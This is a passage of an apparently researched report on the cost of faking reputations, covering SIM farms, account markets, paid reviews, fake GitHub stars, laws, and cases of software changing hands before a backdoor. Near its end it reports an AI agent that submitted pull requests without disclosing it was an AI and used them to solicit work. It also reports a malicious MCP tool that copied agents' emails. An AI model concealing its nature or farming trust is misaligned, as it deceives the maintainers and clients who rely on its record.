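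Much of the difference comes from the type of SIM. Companies that provide phone services to businesses sell virtual numbers cheaply by the thousand, but these numbers often carry data that reveal their origin, and many platforms block them. Numbers on eSIMs or physical SIM cards from ordinary mobile operators are much harder to distinguish from a customer's. But vendors who use physical cards have to buy them and run large banks of phones, so the most reliable verifications cost more in countries where SIM cards do.

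The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. Both explanations are plausible, since an ID rule requires a vendor to provide a name and a document for each card as well as pay for it. But the countries also differ in other ways, and the averages alone do not separate the effect of ID checks from that of expensive cards. A verification in Japan costs about 50 times as much as one in the United Kingdom, but still less than $5. That might discourage someone who needs 10,000 accounts, but not someone who needs 20 reviewers to win a valuable contract.

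### Laws against SIM farms

Russia offers the clearest example of a law reducing supply. After it banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors suspended sales of verifications with Russian numbers as of September 2025, but vendors operating from Russia still sell numbers from other countries. Based on the earlier averages, a buyer who did not need a Russian number could switch to a British one for about two cents more.

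In the United Kingdom, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a good reason. Offenders in England and Wales face an unlimited fine. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, describes a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards, together or in turn. On 3 November, Jackson quoted the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, as saying the ban was "now in force".

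The Act defines a SIM card as a removable physical card, although ministers can extend the definition. In a January debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), members of the House of Lords pressed for the law to also cover devices that use virtual SIMs. Lord Hanson resisted because he considered physical SIM farms the most immediate and proven risk, according to Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms industry body. For fake accounts, this priority is reasonable because platforms already block many virtual numbers. eSIMs from ordinary operators are a more serious gap because platforms find them nearly as hard to spot as physical cards.

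In *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026), a National Crime Agency official says that SIM farms let criminals create huge numbers of fake accounts. When the ban took effect, the mobile operator VodafoneThree announced that its work with the police had led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. The arrests came from intelligence the operator shared with investigators, so they are not evidence that the ban works.

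A better test would track the price and stock of British numbers in the Cambridge index against those of numbers from countries that have no ban. In early December 2026 the ban was only weeks old, too recent for a convincing comparison. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again* reports doubts about the ban's impact, because many scam calls seem to come from abroad. The same doubt applies to phone checks, since a British SIM card can receive texts while roaming in another country.

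### Accounts that come with a history

Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, studied the market for existing accounts. They listed 58 trading sites and focused on the 11 where at least some listings identified the account for sale. Between February and June 2024, they recorded 38,253 Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube accounts for sale. Of these listings, 11,457 linked to the account's profile, so the researchers could check those accounts on the platforms and collect about 205,000 posts.

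The sellers were asking for $64 million in total, but that figure deserves little weight because 345 listings priced above $20,000 account for $38 million of it. It also conflicts with the paper's own breakdown by platform. The largest of the five platform totals is $12.8 million, the middle one is $7.6 million and the smallest is $0.1 million, so together they cannot exceed about $41 million. The median asking price is a safer guide because a few unrealistic prices barely affect it. Beluri and colleagues give it as $157 in their summary and $120 in their conclusion. The conference version, published in October 2025, gives $157.

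The table sets their figures for each platform beside the University of Cambridge's prices for a phone check.

| Platform | Phone check for a new account | Median asking price for an existing account | Median followers advertised | Median followers on linked profiles | Linked profiles inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 (listed as Meta) | $14 | 76,050 | 27,669 | 6% |
| X | $0.10 | $17 | 3,077 | 2,752 | 19% |
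| Instagram | $0.10 | $298 | 26,998 | 8,362 | 46% |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $755 | 20,807 | 1 | 48% |
| YouTube | not given | $759 | 25,700 | 8,460 | 5% |

The median asking price for an X account is about 170 times the price of a phone verification, and for an Instagram account it is about 3,000 times. The difference reflects more than the value of being trusted, because a buyer also gets an audience and sometimes an income. Sellers reported monthly revenue in 164 listings, with a median of $136.

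Sellers' descriptions are also risky to rely on. On all five platforms, the median follower count was higher in the advertisements than on the linked profiles. On TikTok, the linked profiles had a median of one follower. The two medians come from different sets of listings, so the gap does not prove that sellers lie. Sellers also claimed in 185 listings that the account was verified, but none of those listings linked to the account. Some verified accounts were on sale, as 669 of the linked profiles (about 6%) had verified status.

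Most of this trade happens openly. Beluri and colleagues also searched hidden markets, which can be reached only with special software, and found just 65 posts offering accounts. Selling an account breaks the platforms' rules but is not in itself illegal.

To find scams, the researchers used software to sort the English-language posts into 86 groups by topic, read 25 posts from each group and judged 16 groups to be scams. These groups contained about 18,700 posts from 3,769 accounts, a third of the linked profiles. Cryptocurrency scams were the most common, with 8,218 posts. The total for all scams is probably too high, because it includes almost 1,600 greetings and motivational phrases, which the researchers treat as bait for followers, and any harmless posts that the software put in a scam group.

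The scam posts are also little evidence of what buyers do with the accounts they buy. Beluri and colleagues observed no sales, so a seller may have written the posts before finding a buyer. For the same reason, the asking prices do not show what anyone paid. Some listings disappeared during the five months and new ones replaced them, but a listing can disappear because the account sold or because the seller gave up.

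When the researchers checked the linked profiles, 2,259 (19.7%) were inactive. They count all of these as blocked by the platforms, but some owners may have deleted or renamed their accounts, so the true share blocked is at most 19.7%.

If 48% of TikTok buyers lost their account immediately and got no refund, each surviving account would cost an average of $1,452 instead of $755. At YouTube's rate of 5%, the average would rise only from $759 to $799. The actual risk to buyers could be higher or lower, because these rates describe accounts offered for sale, and a change of owner may attract the platform's attention.

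In an earlier study, from 2013, Thomas and colleagues bought accounts on Twitter (now X). Beluri and colleagues credit that study with finding patterns in names and registrations that can expose accounts created in bulk. These patterns may be less useful against the accounts on open sale in 2024, which sellers often marketed individually by topic and audience. Beluri and colleagues could link fewer than 5% of the profiles to one another through shared names, descriptions or contact details. But they had only public information, and a platform that can see how each account registered might link more.

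### What age adds to the price

More than 70% of the linked profiles in Beluri and colleagues' data on accounts for sale were less than about three and a half years old. The paper gives the share created before 2020 as 30% in one place and below 25% in another.

Listings on the hidden markets specify whether an account is aged, so sellers evidently think that buyers care about age. They also charge separately for other qualities. *SecuritySnack*, a bulletin from the internet security company DomainTools, describes a wholesaler that offers new accounts, accounts that have passed China's identity check and accounts with 1,000 followers as different products. Another seller asks between £5 and €300 for advertising accounts that supposedly have "high trust". These are sellers' own claims, and they do not show how much age alone is worth.

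To measure how an account's age affects its price, researchers would need to compare accounts on the same platform with similar audiences but different creation dates. Beluri and colleagues collected prices, follower counts and creation dates, so their data might allow this comparison, but they do not report prices by age.

The cost of producing an aged account is easier to work out. Suppose a new account costs *c* and the platform closes a share *s* of idle accounts each year. To have one account left after *t* years, a dealer must open an average of 1/(1 − *s*)<sup>*t*</sup>, at a total cost of

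*c*/(1 − *s*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

If a new account costs 10 cents and the platform closes half of the idle ones each year, a two-year-old account costs 40 cents to produce. If it closes 80%, the cost is $2.50. A dealer who started two years ago can therefore supply aged accounts cheaply. The price the dealer can charge buyers who cannot wait that long depends largely on how many other dealers also started early.

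In an open agent registry nobody closes idle registrations, so *s* is zero and a two-year-old agent costs no more to produce than a new one, apart from the wait. By mid-2028, the owners of the placeholder agents already registered under ERC-8004 will have a large supply of two-year-old identities. A client should then give little weight to an agent's registration date unless the agent also has a record of real work.

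### AI and the cost of a plausible past

An old account with no activity can look suspicious, so account farmers also need to produce some. Suppose a farmer spends three minutes a week writing one comment for each account. That takes 2.6 hours a year per account, which costs $13 at $5 an hour, far more than the phone check. A language model can write the same 52 comments for a few cents. On these assumptions, AI removes most of the cost of farming an account, but the farmer still has to pay for phone verification and wait for the account to age.

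The University of Cambridge cites a study that uncovered a network of 1,140 fake accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Roozenbeek adds that bots can now tailor their messages to other accounts and are becoming harder to spot. But neither shows how much cheaper account farming has become, or whether such accounts can keep up a convincing history for years. The Cambridge index can't settle this because it tracks the price of phone verification, and Beluri and colleagues covered only five months. The best evidence would be prices for accounts of the same age and activity, tracked since before language models became widely available.

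AI may make it even easier to farm a reputation for an agent, because the farmer does not have to fake the work. A language model can do small translation jobs well enough to satisfy real clients. A farmer could use one to cheaply build a good record that would pass any check for fabrication, and then sell the agent to someone who intends to cheat.

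## Measurements of bought reviews, ratings and stars

Beluri and colleagues could see only account dealers' asking prices. Researchers who study bought reviews have observed purchases more directly, because sellers have to recruit reviewers somewhere and the ratings stay visible afterwards. They have tracked individual products, shops and software projects on Amazon, Taobao and GitHub during and after campaigns to buy reviews, ratings or stars.

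### Paid reviews on Amazon

Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found recruiters by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day between late March and early October 2020, they identified about 23 groups in which sellers were looking for reviewers. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, though many people probably belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

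Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States whose accounts already had a history of reviews. A reviewer found the product by searching Amazon for keywords from the seller, since a direct link might have alerted Amazon. The reviewer bought it, ideally waited ten days, posted a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15, so the seller's main cost was the product itself.

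Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer had bought the product. The label is Amazon's nearest equivalent to the payment receipt that a client can attach to feedback in ERC-8004, and it did not distinguish paid praise from honest praise. The same scheme would cost an AI agent's principal much less, because a humidifier seller gives up a humidifier for every review, while the principal of a translation agent would spend a few cents on computing.

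Research assistants identified about 1,500 products by picking requests from the groups more or less at random. In the weeks after recruitment began, the number of new reviews roughly doubled, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The gain in ratings started to fade within two weeks, and sales fell once recruitment stopped. But the products kept most of their gain in Amazon's search rankings for at least two months, so a buying agent that took the top result would have been misled for longer than one that read recent ratings.

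Sellers also cut prices and advertised more during their campaigns, so the rise in sales alone does not show that the reviews worked. To isolate the effect of the reviews, Sherry He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this period did not get the usual boost, but were otherwise similar to other products with bought reviews. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews themselves increased sales.

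Newcomers and sellers with bad ratings were a minority of the buyers. When the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers, the median product was about five months old and had 45 reviews and a rating of 4.5, slightly better than its competitors. Earlier, unobserved campaigns may have produced some of those ratings. Sellers recruited reviewers during the first month on sale for only 94 of the 1,500 products. Almost none of the products belonged to a well-known brand.

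After the campaigns, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and average ratings ended up lower than before recruitment began. Products that had been on sale for less than 60 days did worst, with one-star reviews making up more than a fifth of their ratings two months later. These results are evidence against some economists' argument that fake reviews work much like advertising, with good products gaining most because satisfied customers then leave real reviews. Some customers may have left one star because the score was inflated rather than because the product was bad, but the pattern resembles Mailath and Samuelson's prediction that inept firms acquire good reputations and deplete them.

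Amazon deleted roughly half of the reviews, according to the working paper. A later version gives 43%, compared with 23% for competing products that the researchers had not seen recruiting reviewers. The deletions usually came too late, since the median deleted review had been up for 53 days and half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. In ERC-8004, nobody can delete another client's rating, so buyers would depend on whoever maintains their list of trusted reviewers to spot the fakes, perhaps just as slowly.

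### Sham sales on Taobao and eBay

Shops on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace with millions of small sellers, could buy good ratings without giving away any goods. In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015) monitored five websites that organised fake purchases and recorded 219,165 tasks from 11,130 sellers over two months in 2014.

A seller deposited the price of the item and a commission with the website. A worker then imitated a real customer, for example by searching for the item, looking at three other shops first, staying on the page for five minutes and chatting with the seller. After the worker paid, the seller entered a parcel tracking number, which the website sold for 40 to 70 cents, and usually shipped nothing. A few days later the worker confirmed delivery and left a top rating. The worker received the price of the item and 80% of the commission, and the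 website kept the rest.

The average commission was between 28 and 38 cents, depending on the website. At those rates, 140 ratings like those of the translation agent would have cost $39 to $53 for digital goods, which need no tracking number. The websites also sold workers Taobao accounts, which were useful mainly for leaving ratings. These cost 20 to 50 cents each depending on age and purchase history, so age and history added at most 30 cents to the price.

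The researchers identified 4,109 cheating shops by accepting fake-purchase tasks for a month, noting the shop and then withdrawing. They compared these with 4,000 randomly chosen shops of similar age and trade. Among clothing shops, the median cheating shop gained 22 to 30 reputation points in four weeks, while the median comparison shop gained none. The 75th percentile was 50 to 82 points for cheating shops and 5 to 8 for comparison shops. The claim that fake purchases build a reputation ten times faster is based on these 75th-percentile figures. But half of the comparison shops apparently sold nothing all month, so the ratio partly reflects the difference between active and idle shops.

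Taobao penalised only 89 of the 4,109 shops (2.2%) during the study, by closing them or resetting their reputation to zero. One of the websites also offered a faster service, for which the seller handed over control of the shop. It charged $96 for 251 points (38 cents each) and $2,080 for 10,001 points (21 cents each). Xu and colleagues tracked 12 shops that used this service. All of them received their points within a day. Their scores then stayed flat for 10 to 15 days, so real customers did not immediately rush in. Taobao later reset two of the shops to zero.

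The researchers concluded that the only difference between a fake purchase and a real one was whether the goods arrived. They advised Taobao to check tracking numbers with the delivery companies. A similar check would be of little use for AI agents, because an agent can deliver a good translation to a puppet client at almost no cost.

Sellers were buying ratings before Taobao's fake-purchase websites existed. *You can buy a positive feedback on eBay for 29 cents* (2007) summarises research by Jennifer Brown and John Morgan on items that eBay sellers listed for one cent. A seller paid eBay 30 cents in fees and received one cent from the buyer, so each positive rating cost 29 cents. eBay's fees set the cost of the attack, as transaction fees do in ERC-8004.

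### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is the main website where programmers share code. Users can star a project, or repository, to bookmark it or show appreciation, and developers often look at the number of stars when choosing software to build on. An AI agent searching for code sees the same number. In July 2024, merchants were selling stars for 10 cents to $2 each, mostly in batches of 50 or 100.

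In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), Hao He, Alexandros Kapravelos and colleagues built a detector called StarScout and applied it to 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Merchants who promise to deliver stars quickly must either open new accounts or reuse old ones, and StarScout looks for signs of both. It flags accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. It also looks for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days. Facebook had used the same group-finding algorithm to detect fake likes.

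StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars. Some of them went to popular projects that probably never bought any, because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that had a month in which more than 50 stars, and over half of that month's total, were suspected fakes. Suspected stars also had to make up over 10% of the repository's all-time total. This left 18,617 repositories, with 3.8 million suspected stars from 301,000 accounts. Fake-star campaigns surged in 2024, and in July almost 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had run one.

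About 90% of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub when the researchers checked. Many had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and Hao He and colleagues infer that most contained malware. They could not inspect the deleted code, but some of the repositories they examined before deletion support the inference. One of these, presented as a blockchain application, had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, and contained code that stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

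Among the surviving repositories the researchers classified, 23% were spam or phishing. AI projects, many of them linked to academic papers or start-ups, were the largest apparently legitimate group, at 17%. These percentages give extra weight to projects that had reached GitHub's list of trending repositories or published installable packages. In a random sample of the rest, 31% were spam or phishing. One repository looked like a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. A year later, it still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars. Someone who checked the code early on and then relied on the star count would have missed the change.

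Of the repositories promoted by these campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days. For those that lasted longer, the researchers estimated how fake and genuine stars in one month related to genuine stars in later months. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, compared with 0.36% and 0.15% for a 1% increase in genuine stars. After that, the association for fake stars turned slightly negative. The estimates may not reflect cause and effect, since an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and neglect the software. They give a start-up a reason not to buy stars, but are unlikely to deter someone who only needs a malware page to look popular for a week.

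The campaigns rarely led to wide use. Only 78 of the repositories appeared on the trending list, and 229 had published packages. About 70% of those packages had no other package in the same registry depending on them. Socket, a security company that took part in the study, checked two million lists of the components in its customers' software and found suspect packages in 283 of them. Those customers may have chosen the packages for reasons other than their stars.

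### Purchases that the studies miss

None of these studies can establish what share of all sellers or projects cheat, because they all start from purchases that left a visible trace. The Amazon researchers could not see sellers who recruited reviewers privately, which may be why they found so few famous brands. On Taobao, the researchers could identify only shops that accepted their account as a worker. More careful shops required better credentials, so their penalty rate may have been even lower than 2.2%. On GitHub, the detector excluded repositories with fewer than 50 suspected stars, although one merchant sold batches of 20.

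Hao He and colleagues tested StarScout on a malware campaign that others had already documented. StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. It might do worse against a start-up that buys a few hundred stars from more convincing accounts. About 15% of the suspected accounts also uploaded code and created projects, and the researchers could not always tell from the profiles whether these accounts belonged to real users.

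They could not measure the rate of false alarms either, because outsiders cannot confirm that a particular star was bought. Instead they checked whether suspected accounts had disappeared, and 57% had, compared with 3.5% of randomly chosen accounts that had starred projects. This suggests that StarScout finds accounts that break GitHub's rules, but GitHub may have removed many of them for spreading malware rather than for selling stars.

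StarScout's published count of 18,617 repositories with campaigns could be too high or too low. If a detector finds a share *r* of all campaigns and a share *p* of its findings are correct, the true number of campaigns is its count multiplied by *p*/*r*. If StarScout found 81% of campaigns and raised no false alarms, the true number would be about 23,000. If it found 81% but 30% of its findings were wrong, the true number would be about 16,100. If it found only half of the campaigns and raised no false alarms, the true number would be about 37,200.

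False alarms are a bigger problem when fakes are rare. In *What They Do in Shadows*, Aggarwal and Kumaraguru (2014) bought Twitter followers at a median price of $8 per thousand, a figure now out of date. They also trained a detector that was right 89.2% of the time. Suppose a detector had that accuracy on both fake and honest ratings, and checked 10,000 ratings of which 100 were fake. It would catch 89 fakes and wrongly flag 1,069 honest ratings. A buying agent that ignored every flagged rating would discard about 12 honest ratings for each fake one.

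### Laws against fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, bans the sale and purchase of fake reviews in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule also bans payment for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, some ways of suppressing criticism, and trade in fake signs of social media influence. It took effect on 21 October 2024, and the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at over $53,000 per violation. If a court counted each review as a separate violation, 140 fake reviews could lead to penalties of more than $7 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying that would add about $7,000 to the expected cost of ratings that sold for about $50 on Taobao.

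Enforcement began slowly. The FTC first sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025). In April 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement for children's growth, whom it accused of rewarding five-star reviews and having employees write fake ones. In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. The complaint alleges that the company invented local repair firms, wrote glowing reviews for them and bought more, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

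Two later FTC cases involve reviews among other complaints. In October 2026, Newsroom America reported that a federal court had halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accused of making false promises to sextortion victims and using deceptive reviews. In November, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that it suppressed negative reviews, broke shipping promises and misled customers about its supply chains. Because the settlement covers all these claims, it doesn't show how much a company would pay for suppressing reviews alone. In all of these cases the authorities had a named company to pursue, but they might not have one if the principal behind an AI agent stayed hidden.

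The United Kingdom's ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which also lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fine companies without first going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations by October 2026. Since April 2026, the CMA had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. These figures cover consumer law in general, including cases about airlines and parking, so they don't show how strictly the CMA enforces the ban on fake reviews.

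*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, found that black markets for Amazon and Google reviews still operate openly, often through Facebook. Suppliers have also started to use AI. In September 2026, Singapore's consumer regulator accused a man of supplying about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews and with reviewers paid through the messaging app Telegram (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026).

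Neither the American rule nor the British regime plainly covers ratings that AI agents give each other. The American rule applies to reviewers who don't exist, so it should cover a company that has a language model invent satisfied customers. It also applies to services in general, so it should cover fake consumer reviews of an AI agent. But it concerns reviews by consumers and celebrities, and if the wholesaler's buying agent rates the translation agent, neither the buying agent nor the wholesaler is clearly a consumer.

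GitHub stars are a similar grey area. BCLP's *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators* (2024) lists followers, likes and saves among the social media indicators that the American rule covers. A star closely resembles a like or a save, but a court might not regard a code-sharing site as social media. In a statement on Meta's personal agent Muse, the CMA (2026) confirmed that British consumer law applies to AI agents as it does to any other product. The law therefore protects people who use such an agent, but the statement does not settle whether a rating written by the agent counts as a consumer review.

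## Case reports of trusted accounts and software that changed hands

Case reports are the best evidence of what buyers do with a whole identity, which the studies of bought reviews and the data on account prices don't show. Many of the well-documented cases involve software that updates itself. Users install a program because its developer has a good record, then accept whatever the developer's account sends them, even if somebody else now controls that account. A single case can prove that a way of gaining unearned trust works, but not how often people use it.

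### Software sold with its users

WordPress is a program for building websites, and outside developers extend it with plugins that add features such as countdown timers. A team in India began building plugins in about 2015 and eventually offered more than 30 under the name Essential Plugin. Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026) reports that the team's revenue had fallen by 35% to 45% by late 2024, and that one of the owners advertised the business on Flippa, a marketplace for online companies. A buyer known only as "Kris" bought it for a six-figure sum in early 2025. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) reports that the plugins had a combined 400,000 installations, so the price was between 25 cents and $2.50 per installation.

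The buyer also acquired the right to publish updates. On 12 May 2025 a new publishing account appeared, and a few days later the old one made its last changes. The new account published its first update on 8 August. The description listed only a compatibility check, but the update added 191 lines of code, including a backdoor that let the buyer run commands on any site with the plugin. The buyer then waited eight months, until 5 and 6 April 2026, when the backdoor began filling websites with spam links and fake pages visible only to Google's indexing software. WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins on 7 April. A forced update the next day disabled the backdoor but left the spam on sites already infected.

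The sale was public. The author's name in the plugins' files changed in May 2025, and Flippa published a case study about the sale in July, a month before the backdoor. But Austin Ginder, the founder of Anchor Hosting, points out that WordPress.org does not review transfers of ownership or tell users about them. Ginder learned of the attack from a client who had seen a warning from WordPress.org, and then used old backups to date each step. GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, attributes the backdoor directly to the sale.

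The sellers may not have known what the buyer intended, but their falling revenue fits the prediction that owners with little future in a business are the most likely to sell to a cheat. Anchor Hosting also describes a cheaper sale in 2017, when a buyer paid $15,000 for a plugin with 200,000 installations (7.5 cents each) and filled it with spam for payday loans. That buyer went on to compromise at least nine plugins.

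Browser extensions, which add functions to a browser, change hands in the same way. QuickLens let users of Google's Chrome browser search for images on their screen. Its developer listed it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. It therefore presumably gained most of its 7,000 users and Google's "Featured" badge after the listing. That resembles account farming, although the developer may not have known what a buyer would do with it.

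The store page for QuickLens showed a new owner on 1 February 2026. On 17 February the new owner released an update that kept the image search working but removed security protections from every web page the user visited. The extension also contacted an outside server every five minutes for instructions. Because the malicious code arrived only while the extension was running, it never appeared in the files a reviewer would inspect. Underhill (2026) reports in *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* that the code tried to steal cryptocurrency and passwords and to read users' email. Google removed QuickLens from the store and disabled it in users' browsers. A second extension from the same developer also had the badge and turned malicious after changing owners. It was still in the store when The Hacker News reported on it in March.

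The QuickLens update asked users for new permissions, which might have made some of them suspicious. A more careful buyer could avoid that request, as the security researcher John Tuckner publicly demonstrated. CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises* describes how Tuckner bought an extension called Website Blocker for $50, paid $5 to transfer it and submitted an update, which went out to existing users hours later. The update was a harmless prank that redirected one web address to a Rick Astley song. The extension already had the necessary permission, so Chrome installed the update without prompting users. Tuckner says the same permission would have let him redirect a company's login page to a copy he controlled.

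This was one small extension, and Google's reviewers might have stopped a malicious update, though the QuickLens case suggests they would not always do so. The experiment does show that the attackers in the criminal cases did not need special skill or inside help, since Tuckner needed only $55 and an ordinary developer account.

At least one extension's ratings eventually fell after it changed hands. Labnol's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision* is a developer's account of selling an extension for the news reader Feedly. A month after the sale, the new owners added code that replaced links on every page with links that earned them a commission. The owners of the infected WordPress sites had less reason to complain, because the spam was invisible to them. A translation agent that started passing clients' documents to a third party could also keep its average of 96 as long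 as the translations stayed good, because the clients would not see what it was doing.

### Rented names and borrowed signatures

Unlike the buyers described so far, who took over a record of real work, some attackers need only a name that passes a check. A US court sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, to five years in prison for supplying North Korean IT workers with American identities. SecurityWeek reports that Didenko's website let workers abroad buy or rent stolen identities, which they used to open accounts on freelance platforms and bid for contracts. He also paid people in the United States to keep "laptop farms" in their homes. These are groups of computers that workers operate from abroad to appear to be in the country.

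The US Justice Department says Didenko managed as many as 871 identities and that the scheme involved at least three laptop farms. Employers paid his clients hundreds of thousands of dollars and reported much of it to the tax authorities as the income of real Americans. The US government seized the website in May 2024, and Polish police arrested Didenko. The Justice Department later said the scheme had stolen the identities of hundreds of people.

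The workers could pass an identity check because the name belonged to a real person, and a location check because the computer was in Virginia or Tennessee. The freelance accounts were new, so the workers were renting eligibility to work rather than a history of satisfied clients. They could then earn that history under the rented name.

Didenko's operation did not need the identity owners' consent, so it could work even if most people refused to lend out their true identities, as Friedman and Resnick hoped they would. A registry that checked the ID of each agent's principal only once, at registration, would face the same problem, and owners who don't know their identities are being rented out can't report it.

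To get a code-signing certificate, a software developer proves its identity to an issuer. It then uses the certificate to sign its programs, so that a user's computer can confirm who published them and that nobody has altered them since. Microsoft (2026) describes a criminal group it calls Fox Tempest, which created more than a thousand fraudulent certificates through Microsoft's own signing service. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity checks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Fox Tempest charged customers between $5,000 and $9,000, and its signatures let them disguise malware as well-known programs such as Microsoft Teams. Microsoft disrupted the operation in May 2026 and has revoked the certificates.

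That price is tens of thousands of times the few cents that vendors charge for a typical phone verification. The products are too different to compare exactly, but the gap suggests that stricter identity checks can make attacks much more expensive. The higher price still did not deter Fox Tempest's customers. They included ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, and one successful extortion can bring in far more than $9,000.

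The trade in certificates has also, in effect, moved from sale to rental. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) explains that criminals used to buy certificates one at a time but now upload their malware to a service that signs it for them. The customer never holds the certificate, so there is no handover to detect. A dealer in AI agents could likewise keep a well-rated agent and pass selected jobs through it for paying customers.

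The malicious code in the QuickLens extension offered users a file called "googleupdate.exe", which Underhill reports bore the signature of a Chinese food company. Software that checks only whether a signature is valid could have accepted the file, but anyone who compared the signer with the supposed publisher would have seen that they didn't match.

People buy old web domains for much the same reason they buy aged accounts. Many security filters distrust recently registered domains, and a domain that is sold without lapsing keeps its original registration date. The buyer of Essential Plugin acquired such a domain along with the business. The team had registered it in August 2021, so it was more than four and a half years old when it began distributing the malicious files, and a filter based on age would not have flagged it. The public registration record did not change to a name in Zurich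 until late August 2025, three weeks after the backdoor was added.

This kind of sale could also affect AI agents. If the principal of an ERC-8004 agent sells the domain where the agent answers requests, the buyer can answer in its place without anyone transferring the agent's identity token.

### Trust built up before an attack

In 2024, an attacker nearly gained control of a large share of the world's Linux servers through XZ Utils, a set of file compression tools included in many versions of Linux. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, earned the open-source community's trust rather than buying or stealing someone's position. This took about two years, according to InfoQ. Jia Tan contributed useful work, became a maintainer with the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer, found the backdoor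 in late March while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

As far as anyone knows, the same principal controlled the Jia Tan identity throughout, so a check for a change of control would have found nothing. A check for fabricated work would also have found nothing, because the early contributions were real and useful. The deception was the implied promise that the contributor would keep behaving the same way. Two years of skilled work is a lot of effort for an attack, but an attacker who expected access to millions of servers could easily have thought it worthwhile.

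Some maintainers hand over control without a long campaign to persuade them. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a software component with millions of weekly downloads, passed it to a volunteer, who added code to steal bitcoin. The volunteer paid nothing for the component's reputation and only had to seem helpful.

The first known case involving a tool made for AI agents was much quicker. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which are provided by programs called MCP servers. One such server, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

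Koi Security describes the earlier versions as a phase in which the developer built a legitimate tool and users came to trust it. But the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the harmful update to 17 September. If both dates are right, the honest period lasted about two days, which is hardly long enough to earn a reputation. Much of the trust probably came from Postmark, whose software and name the package copied, and from the developer's 31 other packages, which would have made the account look established to anyone who checked.

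OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public list of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the update. By then the package had about 1,600 downloads, which can include repeat and automated downloads. Emails still arrived as usual, so neither the agents nor their users had an obvious sign that anything was wrong. An agent that tested the tool only when it was first installed would have kept using it.

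### AI agents with contribution records of their own

Open-source maintainers judge strangers partly by their past contributions, which AI agents can now produce quickly. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer can accept ("merge") or reject. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks. Maintainers of major projects, including the development tool Nx, merged some of them. The agent did not disclose that it was an AI.

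Its purpose was at least partly commercial. It emailed maintainers to ask for paid work and cited the merged pull requests as proof of its competence. They are better proof than Apostol's term "reputation farming" might suggest, because maintainers had looked at the code and accepted it. But the record concealed who, or what, had produced the code. The case shows that an agent can farm a record, but nothing in the report shows that the principal planned to sell the account or misuse it later.

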